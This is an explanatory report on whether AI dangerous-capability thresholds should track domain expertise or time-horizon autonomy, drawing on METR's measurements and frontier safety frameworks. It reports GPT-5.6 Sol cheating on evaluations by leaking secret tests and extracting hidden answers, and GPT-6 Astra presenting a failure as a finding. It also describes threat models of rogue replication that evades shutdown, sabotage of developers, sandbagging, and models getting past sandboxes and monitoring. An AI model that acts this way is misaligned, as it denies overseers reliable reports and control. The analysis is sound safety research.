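# Should dangerous-capability thresholds track domain expertise or general long-horizon autonomy?

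## What a dangerous-capability threshold is and what it can measure

A dangerous-capability threshold is a level of ability, stated in advance, at which an AI developer must add safeguards or stop. Developers set these thresholds in published policies called frontier safety frameworks, which also describe what happens when a model reaches one. Anthropic and OpenAI published early frameworks in late 2023. By June 2025 more than a dozen companies had one, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, lists California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among the laws that build on such frameworks.

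Most dangerous-capability thresholds name a field, usually biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack or AI research itself. A model crosses one when it becomes good enough in that field to make a catastrophe more likely. This report calls these domain thresholds. Some researchers would rather track how long a task a model can finish unaided, whatever the field, because they think much of the danger now comes from this ability. This report calls a threshold of that kind a horizon threshold. The name comes from the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

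### If a model can do this, then that must follow

To set a dangerous-capability threshold, analysts start with a catastrophe, work backwards through the steps an attacker would have to take, and ask which of those steps an AI model could make easier. The threshold is the ability to make such a step easier. A test then estimates whether a model has that ability, and the result determines which safeguard applies.

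The biological threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows all four parts. The threat is a terrorist group using a known biological or chemical agent. The capability is meaningful "uplift" to a novice with basic technical training. Uplift is how much a model improves a person's chance of causing the harm compared with other available tools, and OpenAI uses the tools of 2021 as the baseline. OpenAI tests for it with expert-written evaluations that cover making a weapon from idea to release, including laboratory troubleshooting. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, since a determined attacker might get past the refusals. If the model reaches the threshold, OpenAI must protect it against theft and misuse before releasing it.

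When a model crosses a dangerous-capability threshold, the developer decides separately whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. Crossing the threshold does not by itself rule out release.

Each company has its own names for the levels. OpenAI uses High for abilities that significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical for abilities that open a new route to such harm. At the Critical level, safeguards must be in place even during development. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels originally tied packages of safeguards to levels of capability, with a promise to pause if the next package was not ready. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the term covers only the protections on existing models, and a table of capability thresholds covers future models. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has Critical Capability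 Levels, each defined as the minimal set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by some foreseeable path. Since April 2026, it has also had a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but less than severe.

### Why a capability stands in for risk

Developers ultimately want to limit risk, the chance of a harm multiplied by its size. Aviation regulators can do this directly by setting an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, because they have long records of flights and know how aircraft fail. Nobody has such records for AI-assisted pandemics. A regulator could instead limit the computing power used to train a model, which is easy to measure, but that limit can miss small, efficient models that are dangerous and leave evaluators with too many large, harmless ones to test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI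 Safety Frameworks* (2025) presents capability as a compromise, closer to the harm than computing power and easier to measure than risk.

A capability threshold leaves out who will have access to the model and how well society can defend itself. It also leaves out propensity, which is what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Leaving out propensity matters less for misuse, because the attacker supplies the intent, but it matters a great deal for harm that a model causes on its own initiative.

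### What makes a threshold good

OpenAI says it wants tests with high precision (most alarms are justified) and high recall (most real dangers set off an alarm). Improving one tends to worsen the other. A miss means a model is released without the safeguards it needs. A false alarm delays useful work, and a few in a row would probably make people more likely to ignore the next one. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, saying they could miss emerging risks or be too conservative, and asked instead for a positive case that a model was still well short of the threshold. Under this approach, a model no longer counts as safe just because it didn't set off a test, and the developer accepts more false alarms to avoid a miss. OpenAI reasoned the same way in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), when it could not rule out that Astra,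 an upcoming model, had reached the Critical level for cyberattack.

Lead time, the gap between a warning and the arrival of the danger, matters because safeguards take time to build. In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models each time their "effective compute" (a combined measure of model size, data, algorithms and computing power) grew sixfold. It meant to set the warning threshold low enough that a model would reach it a full sixfold step before the dangerous level. A developer can also act on a forecast. Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic declared its AI research threshold met in November 2026 based on the models it expected, although it did not think its newest released model had reached the threshold.

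A threshold works only if someone can measure the ability it covers. OpenAI formally tracks a category of risk only if it has tests that closely follow the potential for harm. That rule is sensible, but it means that a real danger is not formally tracked if it is hard to measure. Measurement is also getting worse in some areas. Anthropic (2026) admitted in February that it had to rely on judgements "more subjective than we would like" to rule out that a model had reached its AI research threshold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

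A threshold also needs a clear link to a safeguard. In biology the link is clear because a developer can screen conversations for weapons questions and restrict who gets exemptions. Elsewhere, the planned response is often less definite than the term "if-then" suggests. Google DeepMind may decide on specific measures only when a model reaches the level. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. OpenAI promises to halt development at its Critical levels until it has worked out what safeguards would be enough, which is a strict response but leaves the safeguards undefined.

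### Four things that "autonomy" runs together

People on both sides of the dispute talk about autonomy, and the word covers at least four things that can vary separately.

A time horizon measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes it as a measure of difficulty. The parts of a long task have to depend on one another. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, whereas debugging a complex system can be a long task because each fix exposes a fault that makes sense only in light of the earlier attempts.

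Running time is the clock time a model spends working. On tasks they complete, AI agents are typically several times faster than people, so a model may finish a day's worth of human work in a few hours. A model can also run for days on something trivial. Running time matters mostly to the people monitoring the model, because it determines how long they have to notice that something has gone wrong.

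How much supervision a model has depends partly on how it is deployed. The same model can need approval for every command at one company and for none at another. METR's tasks involve no back-and-forth with a person, so METR (2026) acknowledges that it is unclear whether a three-year time horizon would mean doing a three-year project with normal feedback from a manager or alone.

A model may also have a propensity to persist when blocked. If it lacks a password it needs, it might report the problem and stop, or it might look for another way in. Whether it can find one depends on its capability, but whether it chooses to look is a matter of propensity. Google DeepMind considers propensities when it first identifies risks, and again when it weighs the risk that remains after a model has triggered a threshold for AI research or misalignment, but it defines the thresholds themselves as levels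 of capability. Tests probably separate the two less cleanly, since a model that keeps trying after a setback will tend to finish more long tasks. Some of its persistence is then reflected in its time horizon, which doesn't show whether the model would respect a deliberate limit.

A horizon threshold tracks task length. Whatever it reveals about supervision or persistence, it reveals indirectly.

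### The case for each, and the mixed rule

The case for domain thresholds is that scarce expertise limits who can cause serious harm. Most people who might want to start an epidemic lack the necessary knowledge and skill, and a model that supplies these removes the obstacle. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons explicitly describes a model that could replace a type of specialist with perhaps hundreds of members worldwide. Once developers identify the scarce expertise, they know what to test for and what to block.

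Defenders of this view can also doubt that a time horizon is general. METR found horizons on visual computer-use tasks 40 to 100 times shorter than on software, so a threshold stated in hours must also specify the type of task. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a sceptical essay, goes further and finds no way to describe Isaac Newton's unusual productivity by the time horizon of his mind.

One argument for horizon thresholds is that a list of domains leaves out some risks. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI's policy applies only to specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong. A model that can pursue a goal through many steps and recover from its errors could do harm in ways that nobody listed. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) attribute the growth in time horizons mainly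 to reliability, adapting to mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use, none of which is specific to one field. OpenAI warns that a model with both cyber skill and long-range autonomy might get past the company's sandboxes and monitoring, and so undermine its ability to track every other risk.

Time horizons also follow a trend, which should help in estimating how much warning a threshold gives. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a doubling time of seven months, possibly four in 2024. If the danger began at a horizon of 160 hours and the threshold were set at 40, the horizon would have to double twice to get from one to the other, which would give eight to fourteen months of warning.

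That calculation assumes that a model's current time horizon can be measured accurately. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval spans more than three and a half doublings, or roughly 15 to 25 months of progress at the same rates, which is longer than the warning period itself. METR has since added much longer tasks, along with more open-ended ones on which models look weaker. For example, METR staff had models design evaluations for them and found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

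Several existing domain thresholds fall between these positions because their definitions include autonomy. One way for a model to reach OpenAI's Critical level in biology is to complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat, using connected equipment, without human intervention. In cybersecurity, a model can reach Critical by devising and executing a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. Conversely, OpenAI defines Long-range Autonomy, a category it studies but has not yet set thresholds for, as the ability to carry out one of its High threats without human direction.

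### Two models and two rules

Two hypothetical models illustrate the difference. Model A has expert knowledge of virology but loses track of any task that would take a person more than an hour. Model B has ordinary knowledge but reliably completes tasks that would take a person a 40-hour working week. A model crosses the domain threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help towards a known biological weapon, and it crosses the horizon threshold if its time horizon reaches 40 hours.

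Model A crosses the domain threshold but not the horizon threshold. If the developer had only the horizon threshold, a patient novice could consult A in short sessions for half a year. The project is long, but the novice keeps it going between sessions and A only gives a few hundred short answers, so A never does a long task by METR's definition.

Model B does the reverse. If only the domain threshold were in force, someone could use many copies of B to run a fraud. Each copy would keep up a plausible correspondence and forge the invoices, and no step would require more skill than an ordinary office worker has. A defender of domain thresholds can reply that this is large-scale crime but not a catastrophe. OpenAI sets the bar for severe harm at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. How strong this reply is depends on how much harm ordinary steps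 can do when many copies carry them out over a long period.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Harm left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain threshold | Fires | Silent | Long campaigns made of ordinary steps |
| Horizon threshold | Silent | Fires | A novice who consults an expert model in short sessions |
| Both conditions required | Silent | Silent | Both of the above |
| Either condition enough | Fires | Fires | Harm from models that fall short on both counts |

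B might not stay ordinary, however. Given a week and a library, it could perhaps read enough virology to offer the novice much of what A knows. B would then have crossed the domain threshold as worded, but a short quiz would miss this. To fix the test, evaluators could give B the library and the week before scoring it, which would make the biology test partly a test of long-horizon autonomy.

The effect of the mixed rule depends heavily on whether it requires both expertise and endurance or only one of them. If it requires both, as a threshold based on a fully automated synthesis cycle does, neither A nor B crosses it, and only a model with both traits would. If either is enough, both models cross it, but so does every dependable office-assistant model, and the developer then has to find a safeguard suited to a model whose only worrying trait is that it can complete long tasks.

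## How METR measures the length of task a model can complete

To set a threshold at 40 hours, a developer needs a measurement of how many hours of human work a model can complete. The best-known measurements come from METR. Its staff time skilled people on a set of tasks, have a model attempt the same tasks, and fit a curve to the model's successes and failures to estimate the length of task it can complete.

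### From stopwatch to curve

METR's test set at the start of 2026 held 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has clear instructions and a result that a program can check. For most tasks, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to finish as fast as they can, using the same instructions and tools as the models. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.

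The professionals start without knowing the project, and someone who already knew it would usually be faster. METR therefore suggests reading "two hours" as the time a new hire or a freelancer would need. Where METR has no reliable timings, mostly for long tasks, it uses expert estimates or how long a tester took while checking that the task worked. In January 2026, METR had human timings for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

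To test a model, METR connects it to a "scaffold", which is software that gives the model tools and passes the results back to it. Staff adjust the scaffold using practice tasks and then run the model six times on each test task, with limits on time and on how much text the model can generate. Reviewers go through the runs that look like cheating. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

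p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The base-2 logarithm changes by one each time t doubles, so going from one hour to two lowers the odds of success by the same factor as going from eight to sixteen. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half.

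A model's horizon depends on how reliable it has to be. Suppose, with made-up values, that h, the horizon at 50% success, is 16 hours and b is 0.6. Success of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, and dividing it by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings. Halving 16 hours 2.3 times gives a horizon of about 3.2 hours. The same calculation for 99% success, or odds of 99 to 1, gives 7.7 doublings and a horizon of about 5 minutes.

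The slope strongly affects the horizon at high success rates. If b were 0.9 instead of 0.6, the 50% horizon would still be 16 hours, but the 99% horizon would be about 28 minutes. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14.5 hours at 50% and just over an hour at 80%. Those two points imply a slope of about 0.37, and extending the curve to 99% would give a horizon of roughly nine seconds. That figure mostly shows that the curve is a poor guide to high reliability. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could swing the result. It expects 99% horizons to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons have done so. Mahendrakar is more cautious about that inference in *Three hazards under one horizon* (2026), a preprint comparing three accounts of how agents fail, because the choice of account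 barely affects the 50% trend but affects every forecast at high reliability.

A 50% horizon can also mean either that a model always solves half of the tasks of that length and never solves the other half, or that it has an even chance on each attempt at every task. METR found a mixture in GPT-5, which always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. This matters for misuse because an attacker can often try again. Five independent attempts at even odds give a 97% chance of at least one success, but retrying doesn't help with a task the model can never do. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) makes the related point that repeated runs can identify how the risk of failure changes during a task, while a horizon curve can't. METR already makes repeated runs, so a horizon threshold could use them.

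### From two seconds to a working week

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a time horizon of about two seconds. By early 2025 the best models had reached an hour, and by early 2026 about half a day. The last row below comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which recounts METR's November 2026 update.

| Model | Year | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
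| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 9 seconds | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 36 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
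| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (cheating scored as failure) | 2026 | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (longer task set) | 2026 | about a working week | – |

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every 196 days, but growth has been faster lately. In January 2026, METR put the doubling time at 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024, and the November update gives about 3.6 months. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

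Estimates for individual models are less stable than the overall trend. In January 2026 METR revised its test set, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and changing 53, and moved to different testing software. GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR attributes most of these changes to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. If a developer had set a threshold at three hours, GPT-5 would have crossed it five months after its release, without any change to the model.

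The test set was also running out of hard tasks. Only 5 of the 228 take a person 16 hours or longer, and METR warned in May 2026, when it added Claude Mythos Preview, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Once a model solves nearly every task, its 50% point depends on a few of the longest ones, and one or two results can move it by a day or more. For this reason, Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally. A 40-hour threshold would have fallen inside the intervals for both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so METR couldn't have said with confidence whether either model had crossed it.

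### Three horizons for one model

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR tested in June 2026, cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. More tasks wouldn't necessarily solve this problem. METR counts a run as cheating when the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In some runs, Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed what the secret tests contained. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

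METR's estimate of the horizon depends enormously on how it scores those runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | A 40-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Silent |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Fires |
| Scored as successes | over 270 hours | – | Fires |

None of these is clearly right. Scoring a run as a success when the model stole the answer gives it too much credit, because it hasn't shown that it could do the work. The usual rule may give it too little, because it might have been able to do the work without cheating. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that under the usual rule Sol looks about level with Opus 4.6 and weaker than Claude Mythos. Discarding the runs, which seems neutral, left METR with no data on several of the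 long tasks it most needed.

METR (2026) didn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. It judged that Sol wasn't far ahead of other models based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared. It concluded that Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. That was probably reasonable, but there would have been no reliable figure for applying a rule stated in hours. METR also reports that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so rewording a task could change the measured horizon.

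Cheating may get worse as tasks get longer. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, warns that simple checks on the end result are less informative for longer tasks, since a model can satisfy a check without doing the work. A threshold in the hundreds of hours would rely on the tasks where cheating is hardest to catch. One remedy is to have people read the runs, as METR does with those it flags, but longer runs take more work to read.

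### Longer tasks, and tasks that need judgement

METR's update of 20 November 2026 used much longer tasks, which let Kinniment and colleagues measure models that were too capable for the earlier set. On tasks with a checkable answer, the exponential trend continued, and recent models including GPT-6 Astra could finish work that takes a person about a week. The doubling time is now 3.6 months, so a horizon threshold gives less warning. Two doublings, from 40 hours to 160, would take a little over seven months.

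The human times behind this result are less certain than before. Faisal reports that most of those in the new set are estimates. Paying several experts to spend weeks on each of many tasks would be slow and expensive, so "a week" is often someone's opinion of how long the work would take.

The open-ended tasks in the update are the kind that matter for automating AI research. Models had to design evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. They also had to score philosophical arguments, and did worse than people. Such work gives no quick signal of success, and a researcher who picks a poor question may not find out for months. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, has driven progress in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers, but it is harder to use where success is slow to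 confirm or hard to define.

Models are also getting better at judgement tasks. On evaluation design, METR rated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. There are too few judgement tasks to fit a trend, so nobody can yet say whether performance on them lags performance on software tasks by a fixed number of months or is falling further behind. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on judgement tasks to remain hard to establish.

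### Is autonomy one ability?

METR's main test is mostly about software. A 40-hour threshold on it would apply "whatever the field" only if a model's horizon on software predicted its horizon in other fields. In METR's 2025 cross-domain study, horizons in other fields grew exponentially at similar rates, but their levels differed widely. If the 40- to 100-fold gap between software and visual computer use (operating programs through the screen as a person does) still held for a model with a 16-hour software horizon, its horizon on visual computer use would be about 10 to 24 minutes.

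The similar growth rates across fields suggest that something general is improving. Bigger training runs and better recovery from errors would help in many fields at once, and a rise in the software horizon would then be a reasonable sign that other horizons were rising too. But the differences in horizon length are a reason not to treat any particular number of hours as a measure of general autonomy. METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

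So a 40-hour threshold on METR's tasks is, in practice, a domain threshold for software, expressed in hours. It can still be useful, because much of the feared harm would involve software. But a developer worried about a model operating laboratory instruments, for example, would have to measure the model's time horizon on that work separately, with new tasks and new human timings.

### Two checks on real work

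Critics have long said that METR's tasks are too tidy, and METR largely agrees. It describes them as much "cleaner" than most paid work, which involves working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. It also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their scores dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check. It was still unclear how big the difference would be in an actual workplace.

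*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks from staff that would take a person two to four hours. On the illustrative slope used above, a model with a 40-hour horizon would complete about 90% of three-hour tasks. The kind of work mattered as much as its length. Agents succeeded on 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, and on 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

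OpenAI's results look closer to METR's on how fast the horizon is growing than on how long it is. OpenAI's figure for two-to-four-hour tasks was 23% in March. Assuming the same illustrative slope, the rise to 46% over seven months equals about 1.7 doublings of the horizon, or one every four months. This calculation is rough because the true slope is unknown and staff may hand over harder tasks as the agents improve.

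Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws a harsher conclusion from internal data that OpenAI and Google published. Naam puts the 80%-success horizon on real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam also argues that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's extrapolated trend would predict. Naam inferred the METR-based figures from the models' scores on a general index of AI capability, so they aren't direct measurements.

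Naam's objections include impossible tasks, which could explain part of the gap. Staff sometimes ask for things that nobody could do with the information given. Suppose 15% of requests are like this and the illustrative model has a 16-hour horizon on the rest. Its measured 50% horizon falls by about a third, to between 10 and 11 hours. Its 80% horizon falls from 3.2 hours to about 40 minutes, because it must now succeed on 94% of the possible tasks to reach 80% overall. If a fifth of requests were impossible, no task would be short enough for the model to reach 80%. Impossible requests alone wouldn't produce a 33-fold gap, but they make the 80% figure unreliable for comparing a workplace with a test whose designers remove broken tasks.

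Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, instead gave models its own staff's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. It scored the output against the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average. Epoch would have rejected each piece of work or sent it back for revision.

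One of the failures came from a lack of judgement. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. The code for each step worked, and an automatic check could easily have passed it.

Epoch ran the test again in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that all six models fell short of the standard for an employee, including the two in the title, which top Epoch's index of AI capability. Scores are held down over time because tasks that models master are removed, leaving those they still fail. For example, Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

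These results are more reassuring for some harms than for others. An intruder in a computer network quickly finds out whether a password works, and a fraudster finds out when the money arrives. For harms like these, METR's checkable tasks are probably the better guide, and the week-long horizon should be taken seriously. For an AI system trying to speed up AI research by choosing what to study, the judgement tasks and Epoch's results are more relevant, and there models perform well below an expert. A 46% success rate makes an agent a poor choice for unsupervised work, but an attacker running many copies may need only one to succeed.

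### How firm the hours are

Even on METR's own tasks, the time a human needs may not be a good measure of how difficult a task is for AI. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve. Difficulty for the models hardly increased between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

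The best models crossed that flat stretch between the releases of GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so some of the rapid growth in those years may reflect tasks that got longer but barely harder for AI. Above 30 minutes, Fithian found the relation close to METR's straight line. This is encouraging for a threshold set at 40 hours, though the longest tasks are the fewest and the least often timed. Fithian recommends reading every horizon alongside plots that show how well task length tracks difficulty for AI over the range in question.

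*The Horizon Gap* calls two further assumptions contested: that "the same" task means the same thing for models of different eras, and that human times on a benchmark carry over to messier work. METR mostly responds to such criticism by limiting its claims. It says that an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's day of work, and that a 2-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do every intellectual task of that length. METR agrees that the wide intervals are a problem and has responded by adding long tasks. The January revision lowered the top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

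Those intervals leave out some of the uncertainty, because METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with that uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. They rose by 28 to 47% when the analysis accounted for people who tried a task and failed, whom METR leaves out of its average. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person's time and another's would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

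This is somewhat reassuring for forecasters who care about the rate of progress, but a threshold is triggered at a particular level. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so at the current pace that error alone could trigger a threshold stated in hours more than four months early or late. The trend could also be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, because the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

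## Risk limits stated in hours: METR's assessment of GPT-5 and what followed

In 2025, METR used time horizons to argue that OpenAI's newest models couldn't yet bring about certain catastrophes. The measurements could be off by a factor of two, but METR relied on the danger lying well above them. Within about a year, models had passed the highest level that METR had called safe, and METR was basing its risk assessments mainly on other evidence.

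### Three dangers and a short margin

METR spent three weeks testing GPT-5 before OpenAI released it in August 2025. It looked at three threat models, or accounts of how an AI system might cause a catastrophe. The first was AI research speed-up, in which AI makes researchers more than ten times faster. The second was rogue replication, in which a model acquires the resources it needs to run independently of people and evades attempts to shut it down. The third was sabotage, in which a model misleads its developers about its abilities or undermines their further work.

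OpenAI summarised the results in its system card for GPT-5, the safety report released with the model. METR tentatively judged all three dangers unlikely, partly because it measured a horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes, which it considered far too short for any of them. OpenAI didn't include a horizon at which METR would start to worry, but wrote that the conclusions would probably still hold after another improvement as large as the one from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5. That improvement had lengthened the horizon by half, from an hour and a half. Another like it would bring the horizon to a little under three and a half hours, which would take two to four months if the horizon doubles every four to seven months.

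METR wanted a margin because its tests came late. Before any customer has access, a model can speed up or sabotage research inside the company, and thieves can steal it. If METR had found a serious risk in GPT-5, the best time to act would already have passed.

Task length matters more for some of these dangers than for others. Rogue replication is a long project in which each step depends on the last, so a model's time horizon should be some evidence of whether it could succeed. Sabotage might take only one step, such as putting a small, deliberate error in the code for a safety test. METR left general sabotage out of its next assessment, having found it hard to decide which kinds to cover. It thought a convincing answer might require working much more closely with the developer.

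### Ruling out danger for six months

In November 2025, METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a new OpenAI coding model, and measured a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. METR had come to see its earlier margin as circular, since "safe unless the next model is much more capable" doesn't indicate when that might happen. So it tried to estimate an upper limit on the capabilities of models OpenAI could build in the following six months.

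METR resampled its data to estimate a range of plausible values for GPT-5's time horizon and for how fast the horizons of OpenAI's models were growing. It projected each combination forward, treating GPT-5 as 60 days older than it was because OpenAI might have been using an equally capable model internally before the release. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile, which only one projection in forty exceeded. The result for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. Growth from the central estimate at a four-month doubling time would have given about nine hours, so much of the projected rise was an allowance for error.

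METR believed most reasonable versions of this calculation would give a result under 20 hours. It judged that even 20 hours was below what a model would need to cause a catastrophe through research speed-up or rogue replication.

METR argued that the time spent checking AI-written code limits how much AI can speed up research. It estimated that, at least in some areas, reviewing and correcting this code takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it by hand. If review takes 12% of that time, the speed-up can't exceed 1/0.12, or about 8.3, however quickly the model writes. A tenfold speed-up would therefore require AI whose work needs almost no checking. But METR expected the 80% horizon to stay about four times shorter than the 50% horizon, so agents would still fail more than a fifth of day-long tasks.

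For rogue replication, METR argued that a model would face opposition from the police and fraud-prevention teams, so it would have to be much more reliable, on much more complex operations, than METR expected models to be by then. Agents that could solve hour-long programming problems were still making disastrous mistakes when trying to stock a vending machine or organise a simple party. Benchmarks had also overstated how useful AI was. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when allowed to use AI, although they thought it was making them faster. METR therefore treated a horizon as a rough upper limit on what a model could do in practice.

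These are sensible reasons for thinking that 20 hours was safe, but they don't show where danger would begin. METR's examples of tasks longer than 20 hours included rebuilding a Flash video game and writing a program that recommends when and where to stargaze. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max failed all five attempts at the stargazing program. Those failures are evidence that the model's time horizon was below 20 hours, but they are little evidence of how much harm a model with a 20-hour horizon could do.

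The assessment also depended on assurances from OpenAI that METR didn't verify, including that the company had shared every internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR thought the model would easily recognise the tests, so it had to consider whether the model was underperforming on purpose. One reason it gave for doubting this was that the model wasn't reliable enough to manage sophisticated deception. That argument gets weaker as time horizons grow and the measurement becomes more important.

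### Whether later models kept within the projection

OpenAI's models appear to have stayed within the April limit, based on the available measurements. Aigazine reported that GPT-5.3-Codex had a horizon of about 6.5 hours in METR's tests, less than half the limit. The record is incomplete because METR listed GPT-5.5 among the models for which it had not published a horizon.

Anthropic's models came closer to the limit. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was above the worst-case level it had projected for OpenAI in April. METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March, and its later estimate is below that level. By May, Claude Mythos Preview had passed the projected level. The projection covered only OpenAI, so these results don't contradict it. But a projection based on OpenAI's growth rate alone would have been a poor guide for a government that wanted to know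 when any developer would reach 13 hours.

METR also made the projection on its old task set, so the hours are not directly comparable with later estimates. The January 2026 revision raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. With the same increase, 13 hours 25 minutes becomes almost 21 hours, and the 20-hour level becomes 31 hours.

METR might not have been able to measure a 20-hour horizon with its tasks anyway. To see how long a horizon they could measure, METR constructed a hypothetical agent that matched the best result any real agent had achieved on each task. Its horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the tasks that looked faulty. Both were below 20 hours, and METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. So METR had called a level safe without being able to tell reliably when a model had passed it. The longer tasks that put GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about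 a working week came in November 2026, a year after the 20-hour judgement.

### What METR turned to instead

METR had anticipated this, writing after the GPT-5 assessment that extending the approach to rapidly improving models would take considerable work. It began asking what AI agents inside a company could get away with, rather than setting a higher limit in hours.

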